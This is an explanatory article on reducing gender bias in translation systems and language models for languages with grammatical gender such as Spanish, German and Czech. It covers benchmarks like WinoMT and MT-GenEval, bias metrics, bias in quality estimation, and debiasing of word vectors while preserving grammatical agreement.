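# Gender bias mitigation and grammatical accuracy in gendered languages

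## Grammatical gender and social bias

Gender bias mitigation means changing a language model or translation system so that it relies less on stereotypes about women and men. The usual example of such bias is a system that translates engineers as men and nurses as women. In English, mitigation mostly concerns the choice between "he" and "she". In Spanish, German, Czech and Hebrew, gender is also part of the grammar. Speakers mark it on articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs, for doors and spoons as well as for people. A method that weakens a model's use of gender may therefore make its output fairer, less grammatical, or both.

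### Gender as grammar

A grammatical gender is a class of nouns, and in a language with genders every noun belongs to one. In *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Corbett counts a language as having gender only if other words change their form according to the noun they go with, which is called gender agreement. Of the 256 languages in the survey, 144 have no gender, 50 have two and 26 have three. Spanish has two genders, masculine and feminine, and German has these and neuter.

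Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, give an exact test. Two nouns share a gender if, in the same case, number and construction, they always call for the same form of any given agreeing word. Gender is inherent in the noun, while the article or adjective takes it over from the noun, so one changed noun can force changes all along the sentence:

| Meaning | Article | Noun | Adjective | Verb | Participle |
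|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new bridge is finished | el | puente | nuevo | está | terminado |
| The new road is finished | la | carretera | nueva | está | terminada |
| The new teacher (a man) is tired | el | profesor | nuevo | está | cansado |
| The new teacher (a woman) is tired | la | profesora | nueva | está | cansada |

In Spanish, replacing the masculine noun *puente* ("bridge") with the feminine *carretera* ("road") requires feminine forms of the article, adjective and participle. Replacing a male teacher with a female one requires the same changes, so the endings alone do not show whether a sentence is about a person.

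Gender agreement is less consistent in German. Krifka, in *Die grammatische Kategorie Genus*, gives three examples: *ein kleiner Löffel* (a small spoon, masculine), *eine kleine Gabel* (a small fork, feminine) and *ein kleines Messer* (a small knife, neuter). After the verb "is", the adjective loses its ending, and all three are simply *klein*. Participles behave the same way. *Ein beschäftigter Arzt* is a busy male doctor and *eine beschäftigte Ärztin* a busy female one, but after "is" both are *beschäftigt*. German articles and adjectives do not distinguish gender in the plural. In Czech, the adjective after "is" does agree, and so does the past tense of the verb. "Fell" is *spadla* for a spoon (*lžíce*, feminine) and *spadl* for a knife (*nůž*, masculine).

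### Gender and people

Grammatical gender is arbitrary for most things. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that the word for "moon" is masculine in German and feminine in French. In its teaching material, CATEDU (2026), the Aragonese centre for educational technology, calls gender in such Spanish nouns a mere grammatical sign. *Puerta* (door), *crisis* and *sal* (salt), for example, are feminine for no reason related to their meaning.

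The grammatical gender of a noun for a person usually matches that person's gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) distinguishes grammatical gender from referential gender, which is the gender of a particular person as the language expresses it, because the two need not match. The German word for a girl, *Mädchen*, is neuter, while the German *Person* and the Spanish *víctima* are feminine regardless of whom they refer to. A male crime victim is therefore *la víctima*, and a system that "corrected" the article to *el* would make the text ungrammatical without making it more accurate.

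Where a language shows a person's gender also depends on the noun. CATEDU separates Spanish nouns that change their ending, such as *químico* and *química* (chemist), from nouns with a single form, such as *pediatra* (paediatrician). With *pediatra*, the article and adjectives show the person's gender.

Readers can often tell a person's gender from coreference, the relation between two expressions that denote the same person, such as "the doctor" and a later "she". When coreference doesn't indicate gender, they tend to guess. Cao and Daumé note that many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither the grammar nor the word "cousin" supports this. A translation system shows stereotype reliance when it makes the same guess and chooses a gendered word ending to match.

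### Four cases

What counts as a correct gendered form depends on what the word denotes and on what the text reveals. Four cases need separate treatment.

The gender of an inanimate noun is purely grammatical. In Spanish, "the door" is always *la puerta*, never *el puerta*. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in English–Italian translation, excludes inanimate nouns from the evaluation of bias because they have no natural gender to compare with the grammatical one. For the same reason, these nouns are useful for checking whether a method aimed at stereotypes has side effects. If the method changes the gender of the article before *puerta*, it has introduced a grammatical error.

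Sometimes the text establishes a person's gender through a factual gender cue, such as the word "queen" or a pronoun that refers to the person. *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) gives the example "the doctor loves her job", which in German is *die Ärztin liebt ihren Job*. The feminine form *Ärztin* is correct because the doctor is a woman, regardless of how many doctors are men.

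English source text is often ambiguous about a person's gender. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The professor helped the kid", for which a Spanish translator has to choose between *profesor* and *profesora* and between *niño* and *niña*. Human translators faced the same problem with Daphne du Maurier's *Rebecca*, which never states the cook's gender. Translators into five languages with grammatical gender disagreed on whether to make the cook a man or a woman. No single choice of this kind is a factual error. Bias shows only in the pattern, when a system makes doctors men and nurses women over many such sentences. Speakers often use the masculine by convention for an unknown person, and linguists and reformers dispute whether this masculine generic is neutral grammar or itself a bias.

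Finally, other words must agree with whichever form the writer or the system has chosen. For Italian, Rescigno and colleagues list articles, adjectives, possessives, relative pronouns and the past participles that go with *essere* (to be). They also give an Italian version of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" in which the person addressed is *asciutta* (dry, feminine) in the first half and *bravo* (good, masculine) in the second. Either gender would have been acceptable if used in both halves. Words with one form for both genders, like the Italian plural *sensibili* (sensitive), avoid this problem.

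A single word can belong to more than one of these cases. In *die Ärztin liebt ihren Job*, the stem of *ihren*, "her", agrees with the doctor, but the ending *-en* agrees with *Job*, a masculine noun. If the doctor is a man, the word becomes *seinen*, with a new stem but the same ending. An edit that treated *ihren* only as a feminine word would get the ending wrong.

### The doctor and the nurse

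*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) uses the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." Saunders and Byrne argue that a human translating this into German would take "she" to be the doctor and write *die Ärztin*. A system trained on text in which most doctors are men might write *der Arzt* instead.

On that reading the pronoun settles the doctor's noun, the article before it and the German pronoun later on. The nurse stays open, and may be *der Krankenschwester* (a woman) or *dem Krankenpfleger* (a man). The *der* before *Krankenschwester* is the feminine article in the dative, the case for the person told, and only looks like the masculine *der* of *der Arzt*. The word for "busy" is *beschäftigt* throughout. A system could produce any of the following:

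| German output | Agreement | Who was busy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Ärztin sagte der Krankenschwester, dass sie beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Holds | The doctor (or the nurse, as in English) | Correct |
| Die Ärztin sagte dem Krankenpfleger, dass sie beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Holds | The doctor | Correct |
| Der Arzt sagte der Krankenschwester, dass er beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Holds | The doctor, now a man | Biased, but grammatical |
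| Der Arzt sagte der Krankenschwester, dass sie beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Holds | The nurse | Biased and changed in meaning, but grammatical |
| Der Arzt sagte dem Krankenpfleger, dass sie beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Fails between noun and pronoun | Nobody in the sentence | Biased and ungrammatical |
| Die Arzt sagte der Krankenschwester, dass sie beschäftigt gewesen sei. | Fails between article and noun | Unclear | Ungrammatical |

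The fourth output wrongly makes the nurse the busy person. This error is the hardest to catch because the German is fluent, every word agrees, and the roles are the expected ones. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes a similar case in Spanish, in which stereotyped roles turned a female doctor into a man, changing the meaning of the sentence.

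Errors of the fifth type, which are both biased and ungrammatical, occur in practice. Stanovsky and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen". The Spanish output made both the janitor and the baker (*el panadero*) masculine but kept the pronoun feminine (*ella*, "she"). Most scholars of agreement, including Corbett, count the match between a pronoun and its antecedent as agreement. By that standard the output is ungrammatical, except on the strained reading that *ella* refers to some third person.

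Saunders and Byrne's baseline system shows how the third type of error arises. It translated "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" using *den Entwickler*, a male developer, and then *er*, "he", although the English pronoun was "she". Such systems usually generate text from left to right, so a wrong noun early in the sentence can lead to a later pronoun that agrees with the noun but contradicts the source.

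All these verdicts depend on whom "she" refers to. In English it could also be the nurse. If the nurse was the busy one, *Krankenschwester* is obligatory, the doctor's gender is unspecified, and the fourth output is correct. A translator therefore has to work out whom the pronoun refers to before choosing gendered forms. People rarely find this hard. Human agreement was roughly 95 per cent on the two English test sets that Stanovsky and colleagues combined, both built from sentences with two people and a pronoun. Translation systems have made more mistakes. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives two Italian examples that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper referred to as "he" in the English became the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" became the masculine *il contadino*.

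### Why English hides the problem

In the English sentence "The doctor said she was busy", changing "she" to "he" is enough to change the doctor's gender. In German, the article, noun and pronoun must all change. Spanish can omit the pronoun, but the adjective for "busy" still marks gender, as *ocupada* or *ocupado*.

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues compare how languages express "she is a good friend". Turkish uses *o iyi bir arkadaş* for both a woman and a man. Spanish uses *ella es una buena amiga* for a woman and *él es un buen amigo* for a man, and only the verb is the same in both. English is close to Turkish in this respect. Corbett classes it as one of the rare languages whose gender system is based only on pronouns, while Cao and Daumé, who do not count pronouns as grammatical gender, hold that English has none. On either view, English articles and adjectives do not change with the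 gender of a noun.

A researcher who works on English can balance or swap "he" and "she" with little risk to the grammar of the rest of the sentence, and so has little reason to test for agreement afterwards. The same method may not preserve agreement when someone applies it to German. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues warn more generally that assumptions and solutions from research on a single language may not transfer beyond English.

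Translating through English can also lose gender information that was marked in the source language. Cabrera and Niehues consider translation from Italian into French by way of English. An Italian woman who writes *mi sentivo esclusa* marks her gender on the participle. The English "I felt alienated" does not mark gender, so the French translator, human or machine, must guess between *isolée* and *isolé*.

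### Two hypotheses

Grammatical fidelity means that words in the output agree with each other and have the inflections that the factual gender cues require. How does this fidelity change when a method reduces reliance on stereotypes?

One hypothesis is that reducing gender bias conflicts with preserving grammatical accuracy because both use the same gender information. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates the risk with two English prompts. A model should give "he" and "she" equitable probabilities after "The salesperson laughed because", but should still strongly favor "he" after "The king laughed because". In German, the conflict arises earlier in the sentence, at the article. A system translating "the salesperson" without further context has reason to balance *der* and *die*, but it needs *der* before *König* (king) and *die* before *Gabel* (fork). If a model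 computes these choices from overlapping internal signals, a method that reduces the stereotype may also make the model less likely to choose the correct articles for *König* and *Gabel*.

The rival hypothesis is that mitigation and fidelity support each other. A system that writes *der Arzt* for someone the source identifies as a woman has made a translation error, regardless of whether the result is also unfair. If mitigation weakens the stereotype's influence, the system is more likely to choose the form that matches the source pronoun. The noun is then correct, and the words that agree with it may be too.

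If bias mitigation conflicts with grammatical accuracy, errors should increase after an intervention on inanimate nouns, on agreeing words and on words for people such as kings and queens. If the two support each other, women in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated jobs should receive the correct form more often when the text makes their gender clear, with no loss of agreement. Cases where the text leaves a person's gender open cannot distinguish between the hypotheses, because either form is acceptable as long as the other words agree with it. Both outcomes can also occur together, since the same method might correct the form used for a female doctor and introduce a gender error in the word for "fork". A test that records only the gender of one person per sentence, such as the widely used set by Stanovsky and colleagues, would detect only the improvement.

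## How bias, gender accuracy and grammar are measured

WinoMT, the test by Stanovsky and colleagues, records the gender of one noun per sentence. Other tests cover the words that agree with the noun, sentences that leave gender open, or overall translation quality. A system can improve on one test and get worse on another.

### The WinoMT test

WinoMT consists of 3,888 English sentences from two older coreference test sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two people and uses a pronoun for one of them. That person is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and of neutral gender in 240. According to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), 1,584 sentences match the gender stereotype of the job, 1,584 go against it and 720 are neutral. In one sentence that goes against the stereotype, a developer argues with a designer because "she" dislikes the design,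 and "she" refers to the developer.

Scoring a Spanish system on this sentence takes four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence, for example as *El desarrollador discutió con la diseñadora porque no le gustaba el diseño*.
2. A word-alignment program matches "the developer" with *el desarrollador*.
3. A morphological analyser for Spanish labels *el desarrollador* as masculine.
4. The scorer compares this label with the known gender, which is feminine, and records an error.

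The method doesn't need human reference translations, so researchers can extend it to new languages fairly easily. Stanovsky and colleagues began with eight languages, including Spanish, German and Hebrew. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) added Czech and Polish.

Errors in alignment and analysis sometimes produce the wrong gender label. Stanovsky and colleagues asked native speakers to label 100 outputs for every system and language. The automatic labels matched theirs 87 per cent of the time, while two native speakers agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the written form does not show gender. Hebrew spells the words for a male and a female baker identically unless the writer adds vowel marks, and the French and Italian article *l'* is the same for both genders.

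### Accuracy, ΔG and ΔS

WinoMT has three main metrics. Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated noun for the person has the gender indicated in the source. ΔG is the F1 score for masculine referents minus the F1 score for feminine referents. F1 combines precision and recall. For masculine referents, precision is the share of people translated as masculine who are men, and recall is the share of men who are translated as masculine. ΔS is the score on stereotypical role assignments minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues compute ΔS from F1 scores, whereas Saunders and Byrne define it as a difference in accuracy, so values from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

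ΔG and ΔS should both be zero, but a zero means little without high accuracy. For example, a test set might have 100 men and 100 women, half of each in stereotypical jobs. A system that uses masculine forms for everyone is right about all the men and none of the women, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. Masculine precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Feminine F1 is 0, so ΔG is about 67 points. Accuracy is 50 per cent on both the stereotypical jobs and the others, so ΔS is 0, the same score as a system with no stereotyping would get.

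Other simple systems produce misleading zeros too:

| Invented system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random (on average) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always correct | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Real systems come close to the first two rows. Saunders and Byrne's English–Spanish baseline had a ΔS of only 2.0, but its accuracy was 49.6 per cent, its ΔG was 36.7, and it produced 6.3 masculine forms for every feminine one. Saunders and Byrne therefore recommend reading ΔS together with the ratio of masculine to feminine forms, which should be close to 1 on a balanced set. By contrast, Microsoft's 2019 English–German system had a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2. It handled men and women equally well overall, but did much better when their jobs matched gender stereotypes.

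Accuracy can also rise for the wrong reason. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before mentions of women in WinoMT and "handsome" before mentions of men, and Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian. The sentences already contained a pronoun that settled the person's gender. Accuracy rose because a stereotype about looks counteracted a stereotype about jobs, so the gain is not evidence that the system had become better at using the pronoun.

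### Testing more than one noun

WinoMT would accept *la doctora está cansado*, where the noun is correctly feminine but the adjective *cansado* ("tired") is wrongly masculine. It also checks only one of the two people mentioned in each sentence.

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test for translation from English into eight languages. Its sentences come from Wikipedia, and professional translators wrote two translations of each, differing only in the gendered words. For a sentence about a librarian who is run over by a car, the Spanish versions begin *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado* and *La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada*. An output fails if it contains any word found only in the version with the wrong gender. The librarian here is a man, so *El bibliotecario es luego atropellada* fails because its participle is feminine, although the noun is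 correct.

One part of MT-GenEval has 1,100 sentences whose gender cue is in an earlier sentence. Another has 300 pairs of sentences that differ in the person's gender, such as "Her family moved to the midwest" and "His family moved to the midwest". A pair counts as correct only if the system translates both sentences correctly. A system that always uses masculine forms would score about 0 on the pairs, but 50 per cent for accuracy on a balanced set.

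The MT-GenEval score depends on which words the translators chose. If their two versions use *doctora* and *doctor*, and a system calls a woman *médico* without an article, the score misses the error because *médico* is in neither version. On sentences with earlier context, the automatic score matched human judgements with F-scores between 0.80 for Hindi and 0.89 for Spanish. Currey and colleagues exclude inanimate nouns and ambiguous sources, so the test cannot detect side effects on either.

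*MuST-SHE*, from Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) in Italy, contains 3,367 extracts of real speech from TED talks, with translations into Spanish, French or Italian. Each extract has at least one English word without gender that needs a masculine or feminine translation. As in MT-GenEval, every reference has a copy with the gender of those words swapped. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) score the outputs in two stages. They calculate term coverage, the share of annotated words that the system produced in either gender, and then gender accuracy among those words. If a system produces 60 of 100 annotated words and 45 of them have the right gender, coverage is 60 per cent and accuracy is 75 per cent. Readers need both figures because a method that leads a system to paraphrase could raise accuracy by avoiding difficult words.

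In *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (2022), Savoldi and colleagues extended MuST-SHE by hand-labelling the part of speech of each gendered word and the chains of words that must agree. In Spanish *una buena amiga* (a good friend), for instance, the article, adjective and noun would form one chain. Researchers can use these labels to check whether errors are concentrated in adjectives or verbs, and whether a system inflects a whole chain consistently. Of the translation tests described here, this one comes closest to measuring agreement.

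### Grammar tests for language models

Researchers can also test agreement without translation. In a minimal-pair test, they give a language model a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs by one word, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. A French pair might contrast *la fille est tombée* (the girl fell) with the ungrammatical *la fille est tombé*. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

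*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such collection, with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. A program built the pairs from real sentences by changing the number, person or gender of a verb or participle. They include gender agreement between subject and verb in 34 languages, and between subject and participle in 26. The subjects can be ordinary nouns, whether or not they denote people, so the pairs cover some of the grammar that translation tests leave out.

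Further training can weaken grammatical agreement. Gemma 3 27B scored 91.3 per cent on gender agreement between subject and verb after its initial training, while the chat version scored 86.3 per cent. On participles, the score fell from 91.7 to 86.7 per cent. Across 42 models, Jumelet and colleagues estimated that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 points. Post-training changes many behaviours at once, so the fall does not show that bias mitigation damages grammar, but researchers still need to test whether agreement survives an intervention.

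MultiBLiMP has no pairs for agreement between articles and nouns or between adjectives and nouns, where much of the gender marking in Spanish and German occurs. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the benchmark as "fairly simple" and notes that small models with 125 million parameters average 95.8 per cent on European languages. Each agreement condition in a language has at most 100 pairs, so slight damage to a model's grammar may go unnoticed. Jumelet and colleagues also report the average difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair, which helps because it can shrink long before the model starts to choose the wrong sentence.

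### Sources that leave gender open

For ambiguous sources, researchers measure how often each form appears, and some also use entropy to measure how uncertain a model is about gender. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT to Basque, which has no grammatical gender and no gendered pronouns. Their 1,827 sentences lack the gender cue that the English pronoun supplies. All the systems they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured masculine forms in Spanish and French.

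They also compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country. In Spanish, GPT-5's choice of gender correlated moderately (0.49) with the share of women in each job, but a correlation doesn't show whether the translations favour one gender overall. Men make up 3.5 per cent of housekeepers there, but the share of masculine Spanish forms for housekeepers, averaged over the systems, was about 24 times that.

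High accuracy on sources that make gender clear does not rule out a bias towards the masculine. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*, found that English–German speech translation systems performed comparably on masculine and feminine forms when the context settled the gender, but preferred the masculine when the speaker's gender was ambiguous.

### What general quality scores hide

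Researchers usually check whether a debiased system still translates well by scoring its translations of ordinary text. BLEU measures how many word sequences an output shares with a human reference translation, and chrF does the same for character sequences. COMET is a neural model trained to predict human ratings of translations.

A gender error has little effect on scores such as BLEU and chrF. *Cansado* and *cansada* share six of their seven letters, so chrF gives the wrong form most of the credit it would give the right one. A large test set also dilutes gender errors. In Saunders and Byrne's training data, only 11 to 12 per cent of the English sentences contained a gendered word such as "he" or "woman". WinoMT has no reference translations, so nobody can calculate BLEU on the sentences whose translations a debiasing method is most likely to change.

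Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much BLEU can miss. They built a test set, SimpleGEN, from 1,332 short sentences such as "That physician is a funny lady!", in which a second word makes the person's gender clear. A dictionary of job titles then determines whether the Spanish or German noun has the right gender. They applied common methods for making translation faster: considering one candidate at a time, simplifying the attention mechanism, using fewer decoder layers, and storing the model's numbers with less precision. These are the English–German results, averaged over three training runs:

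| Measure | Baseline | Simplified attention only | All speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding time (seconds) | 3,653 | 2,600 | 733 |
| BLEU | 27.2 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Correct, men in male-stereotyped jobs | 74.2% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Correct, women in female-stereotyped jobs | 57.5% | 58.0% | 46.3% |
| Correct, men in female-stereotyped jobs | 52.3% | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Correct, women in male-stereotyped jobs | 31.6% | 23.9% | 14.8% |

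With simplified attention alone, BLEU barely changed, and accuracy rose slightly for people in stereotypical jobs but fell by almost eight points for women in male-stereotyped jobs. With all the speed-ups, BLEU fell by 9 per cent of its starting value, while accuracy for these women fell by more than half. In Spanish, BLEU fell from 33.2 to 31.1, and accuracy for these women fell from 41.7 to 29.5 per cent.

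Some of the decline may not come from gender errors, because Renduchintala and colleagues count only clearly correct nouns, and a few outputs are plural or unrecognisable. They studied speed rather than debiasing, but found that reliance on stereotypes grew while BLEU barely changed. This matters for debiasing because an unchanged BLEU score is the usual evidence that a method has done no harm.

Comparing quality by gender is more informative than a single score. On the paired sentences of MT-GenEval, Currey and colleagues found that three commercial systems scored on average 9.6 BLEU points higher when the person was a man. Wrong gender endings also lower BLEU, so they explain part of such a gap, but not all of it. A German speaker who examined the sentences with the largest gaps found that most also differed in passages unrelated to gender. For example, one of Currey and colleagues' own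 German systems translated "I wanted my mother back" as "I took care of my mother", but translated the same sentence about a father as "I wanted my father".

The gap nearly disappears when the target language has no grammatical gender. Murillo and colleagues translated masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish and English sentences into Basque, and most of the differences in quality were small and not significant. They used newer systems and different metrics than Currey and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap in the earlier study came from inflection.

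### Bias in quality estimation

Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a human reference. Developers use it to select training data and to choose among candidate translations, so any bias in the scores can carry over into translation systems. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 quality estimation metrics on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the English left the gender ambiguous, most metrics scored the masculine version higher than the equally valid feminine one. Most also scored gender-neutral wording lower than gendered wording.

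The differences per sentence are often small, but they matter when developers apply a cut-off. For English–Italian, Zaranis and colleagues filtered translations of ambiguous sentences with CometKiwi 23 XXL, a metric related to COMET that needs no reference translation. With a threshold of 0.8, they kept 75 per cent of the masculine translations and 63 per cent of the feminine ones. A developer who filtered training data this way would unintentionally increase its share of masculine translations.

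Even when the sentence itself made the gender clear, most metrics made more errors on women. CometKiwi 22 scored the wrong form at least as high as the right one in 11 per cent of cases, and this happened 1.7 times as often for women as for men. Zaranis and colleagues then moved the gender cue into a preceding sentence. When they also gave the metric a translation of that sentence, its errors fell from 28 to 19 per cent, mainly because it did better on men, and the ratio of errors on women to errors on men rose from 0.84 to 6.68.

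A metric may appear unbiased only because it is insensitive to gender. Zaranis and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B, a language model, to rate translations, and it gave almost equal scores to feminine and masculine versions of ambiguous sentences. When the preceding sentence made the gender clear, it still gave the right and wrong versions the same score 85 per cent of the time. A ΔS of zero is misleading in the same way when a system's output is all masculine.

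In *FairQE*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to correct for gender bias in translation quality metrics. A language model looks for gender cues in the source and writes versions of the translation with other genders. An ordinary quality metric scores all the versions, and the language model gives its own rating, taking the cues into account. The more bias the metric's scores show, the more weight the language model's rating gets. For ambiguous sources, the bias *b* is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and the weight is 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*).

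Suppose the metric gives a masculine version 0.80 and the feminine version 0.74, while the language model gives both 0.82. The bias is 0.06 and the weight is about 0.23. The final scores are then about 0.80 and 0.76, which narrows the gap by roughly a quarter.

The published results show a partial correction of the bias. With CometKiwi 22 as the underlying metric, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores over six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994. When the source made the gender clear, the correct Hindi version scored higher in 74.0 per cent of pairs, up from 55.3 per cent. Neutral translations still scored slightly below gendered ones. Accuracy also improved on English–German, the only pair on which Jang and colleagues tested general performance, with the average correlation with human ratings rising from 0.743 to 0.812. GEMBA-MQM, a purely prompted metric, had a higher correlation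 (0.830) but favoured masculine forms more strongly than CometKiwi 22 did.

Zaranis and colleagues studied metrics that work without references, so their results do not show that COMET has the same bias when it compares an output with a human translation. A reference can also introduce bias. If the source is ambiguous about gender and the reference is masculine, an equally good feminine translation will lose points.

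### Measuring a tradeoff

To find out whether a method trades grammar for fairness, researchers need to test the same system before and after the change and report four outcomes together:

| Outcome | What to report | Error that the other outcomes can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | Separate figures for women and men, each in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs | Gains for men in female-stereotyped jobs that offset losses for women in male-stereotyped jobs |
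| Agreement across the sentence | The share of agreeing words or chains that are correct, for people and for inanimate nouns | *La doctora está cansado*, or *el puerta* for "the door" |
| Ambiguous sources | The proportions of masculine, feminine and neutral forms | A switch from making every doctor a man to making every doctor a woman |
| General translation quality | BLEU or chrF together with COMET, on ordinary text | Fluent sentences with missing or changed content |

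Existing tests cover grammatical agreement with nouns for things least well. WinoMT, MT-GenEval, MuST-SHE and SimpleGEN all concern people. MultiBLiMP includes nouns for things but tests only whether verbs and participles agree with them. Researchers who want to know whether a debiased Spanish system still writes *la puerta* ("the door") have to add such phrases to the test themselves.

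## Removing gender from word vectors

Some of the first methods for reducing gender bias changed word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models and translation systems use to represent words. A program learns a word's vector from the words that appear near it, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In English text, "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "manager" does, and its vector is closer to the vector for "she".

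### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced hard debiasing for English in 2016. It works in three steps:

1. Take pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the direction that these differences share most strongly (their first principal component), and scale it to unit length. This is the gender direction *s*.
3. Replace the vector *w* of every word that should be neutral by *w* − (*w*·*s*)*s*.

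The dot product *w*·*s* measures how far a word's vector *w* extends along the gender direction *s*. Because *s* has length 1, subtracting (*w*·*s*)*s* from *w* leaves a vector with no component along *s*. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "king", keep their original vectors.

Most English nouns belong on the neutral list. In a language with grammatical gender, the vectors for inanimate nouns can also lean masculine or feminine, about as much as those for some English job titles. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) measured this lean using the difference between "he" and "she" as the gender direction, with negative scores meaning feminine. The English "manager" scored 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. With the Italian equivalents, *lui* and *lei*, the masculine *secolo* (century) scored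 0.073 and the feminine *zuppa* (soup) −0.079.

Word vectors probably group nouns by gender because of grammatical agreement. In Italian text, the masculine noun *viaggio* (journey) appears near masculine forms such as *lungo* (long), while the feminine noun *gita* (trip) appears near *lunga*. Most of the ten words closest to *gita* were feminine, and *viaggio* was not among them, although "journey" was among the ten closest to "trip" in English. In *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, Onnis and Lim found that inanimate nouns in 26 languages lay closer to whichever of the words "male" and "female" matched their grammatical gender. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) found that these grammatical associations were stronger than stereotypical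 ones, such as the link between careers and men.

### Separating grammatical and social gender

An invented example in two dimensions shows how hard debiasing can damage grammar. Let the grammatical axis be (1, 0), with masculine nouns on the positive side. Spanish *hombre* (man) and *mujer* (woman) differ in grammatical gender as well as in meaning, so a direction computed from such pairs will slant towards the grammatical axis. Suppose the measured social direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a masculine noun has the vector (0.9, 0.5). The noun's lean is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94, and hard debiasing gives

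(0.9, 0.5) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.336, −0.252).

The grammatical component has fallen from 0.9 to 0.336, a loss of 63 per cent. The second component, which is the part of the social direction unrelated to grammar, has changed sign, so the noun now leans slightly feminine on it.

The solution is to make the social direction orthogonal to the grammatical axis before removing it. Subtracting the overlap gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) at unit length. The noun's component along this new direction is 0.5, and removing it leaves (0.9, 0), with the grammatical component intact.

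Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, applied this correction to Spanish and French vectors trained on Wikipedia. They computed the social direction, which they call semantic, from pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*. They computed the grammatical direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction that best separates two groups. The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, compared with 0.6 in the invented example. With that overlap, hard debiasing would remove about 15 per cent (0.389²) of the grammatical component of a noun that had no social component.

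After the correction, most of the inanimate nouns that Zhou and colleagues plotted lay near zero on the social direction. The masculine and feminine forms of job titles were equally far from zero on the grammatical direction, but the feminine forms were farther from zero on the social direction. Zhou and colleagues treated this asymmetry as the bias to remove. They deleted the social component of inanimate nouns and moved both forms of each job title along the social direction until they were equally far from a chosen midpoint. For example, if *enfermero* (male nurse) were at 0.2 and *enfermera* (female nurse) at −0.5, adding 0.15 to both would put them at 0.35 and −0.35, keeping the two forms distinct as grammatical agreement requires.

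In the most effective version, Zhou and colleagues first debiased English vectors, aligned the Spanish or French ones with them, and then made this shift:

| Measure | Spanish before | Spanish after | French before | French after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between masculine and feminine job titles in association with gender words | 3.69 | 0.31 | 2.34 | 0.24 |
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.722 |
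| English words translated correctly at the first attempt | 79.2% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Analogy score, feminine job titles | 0.207 | 0.345 | 0.166 | 0.313 |
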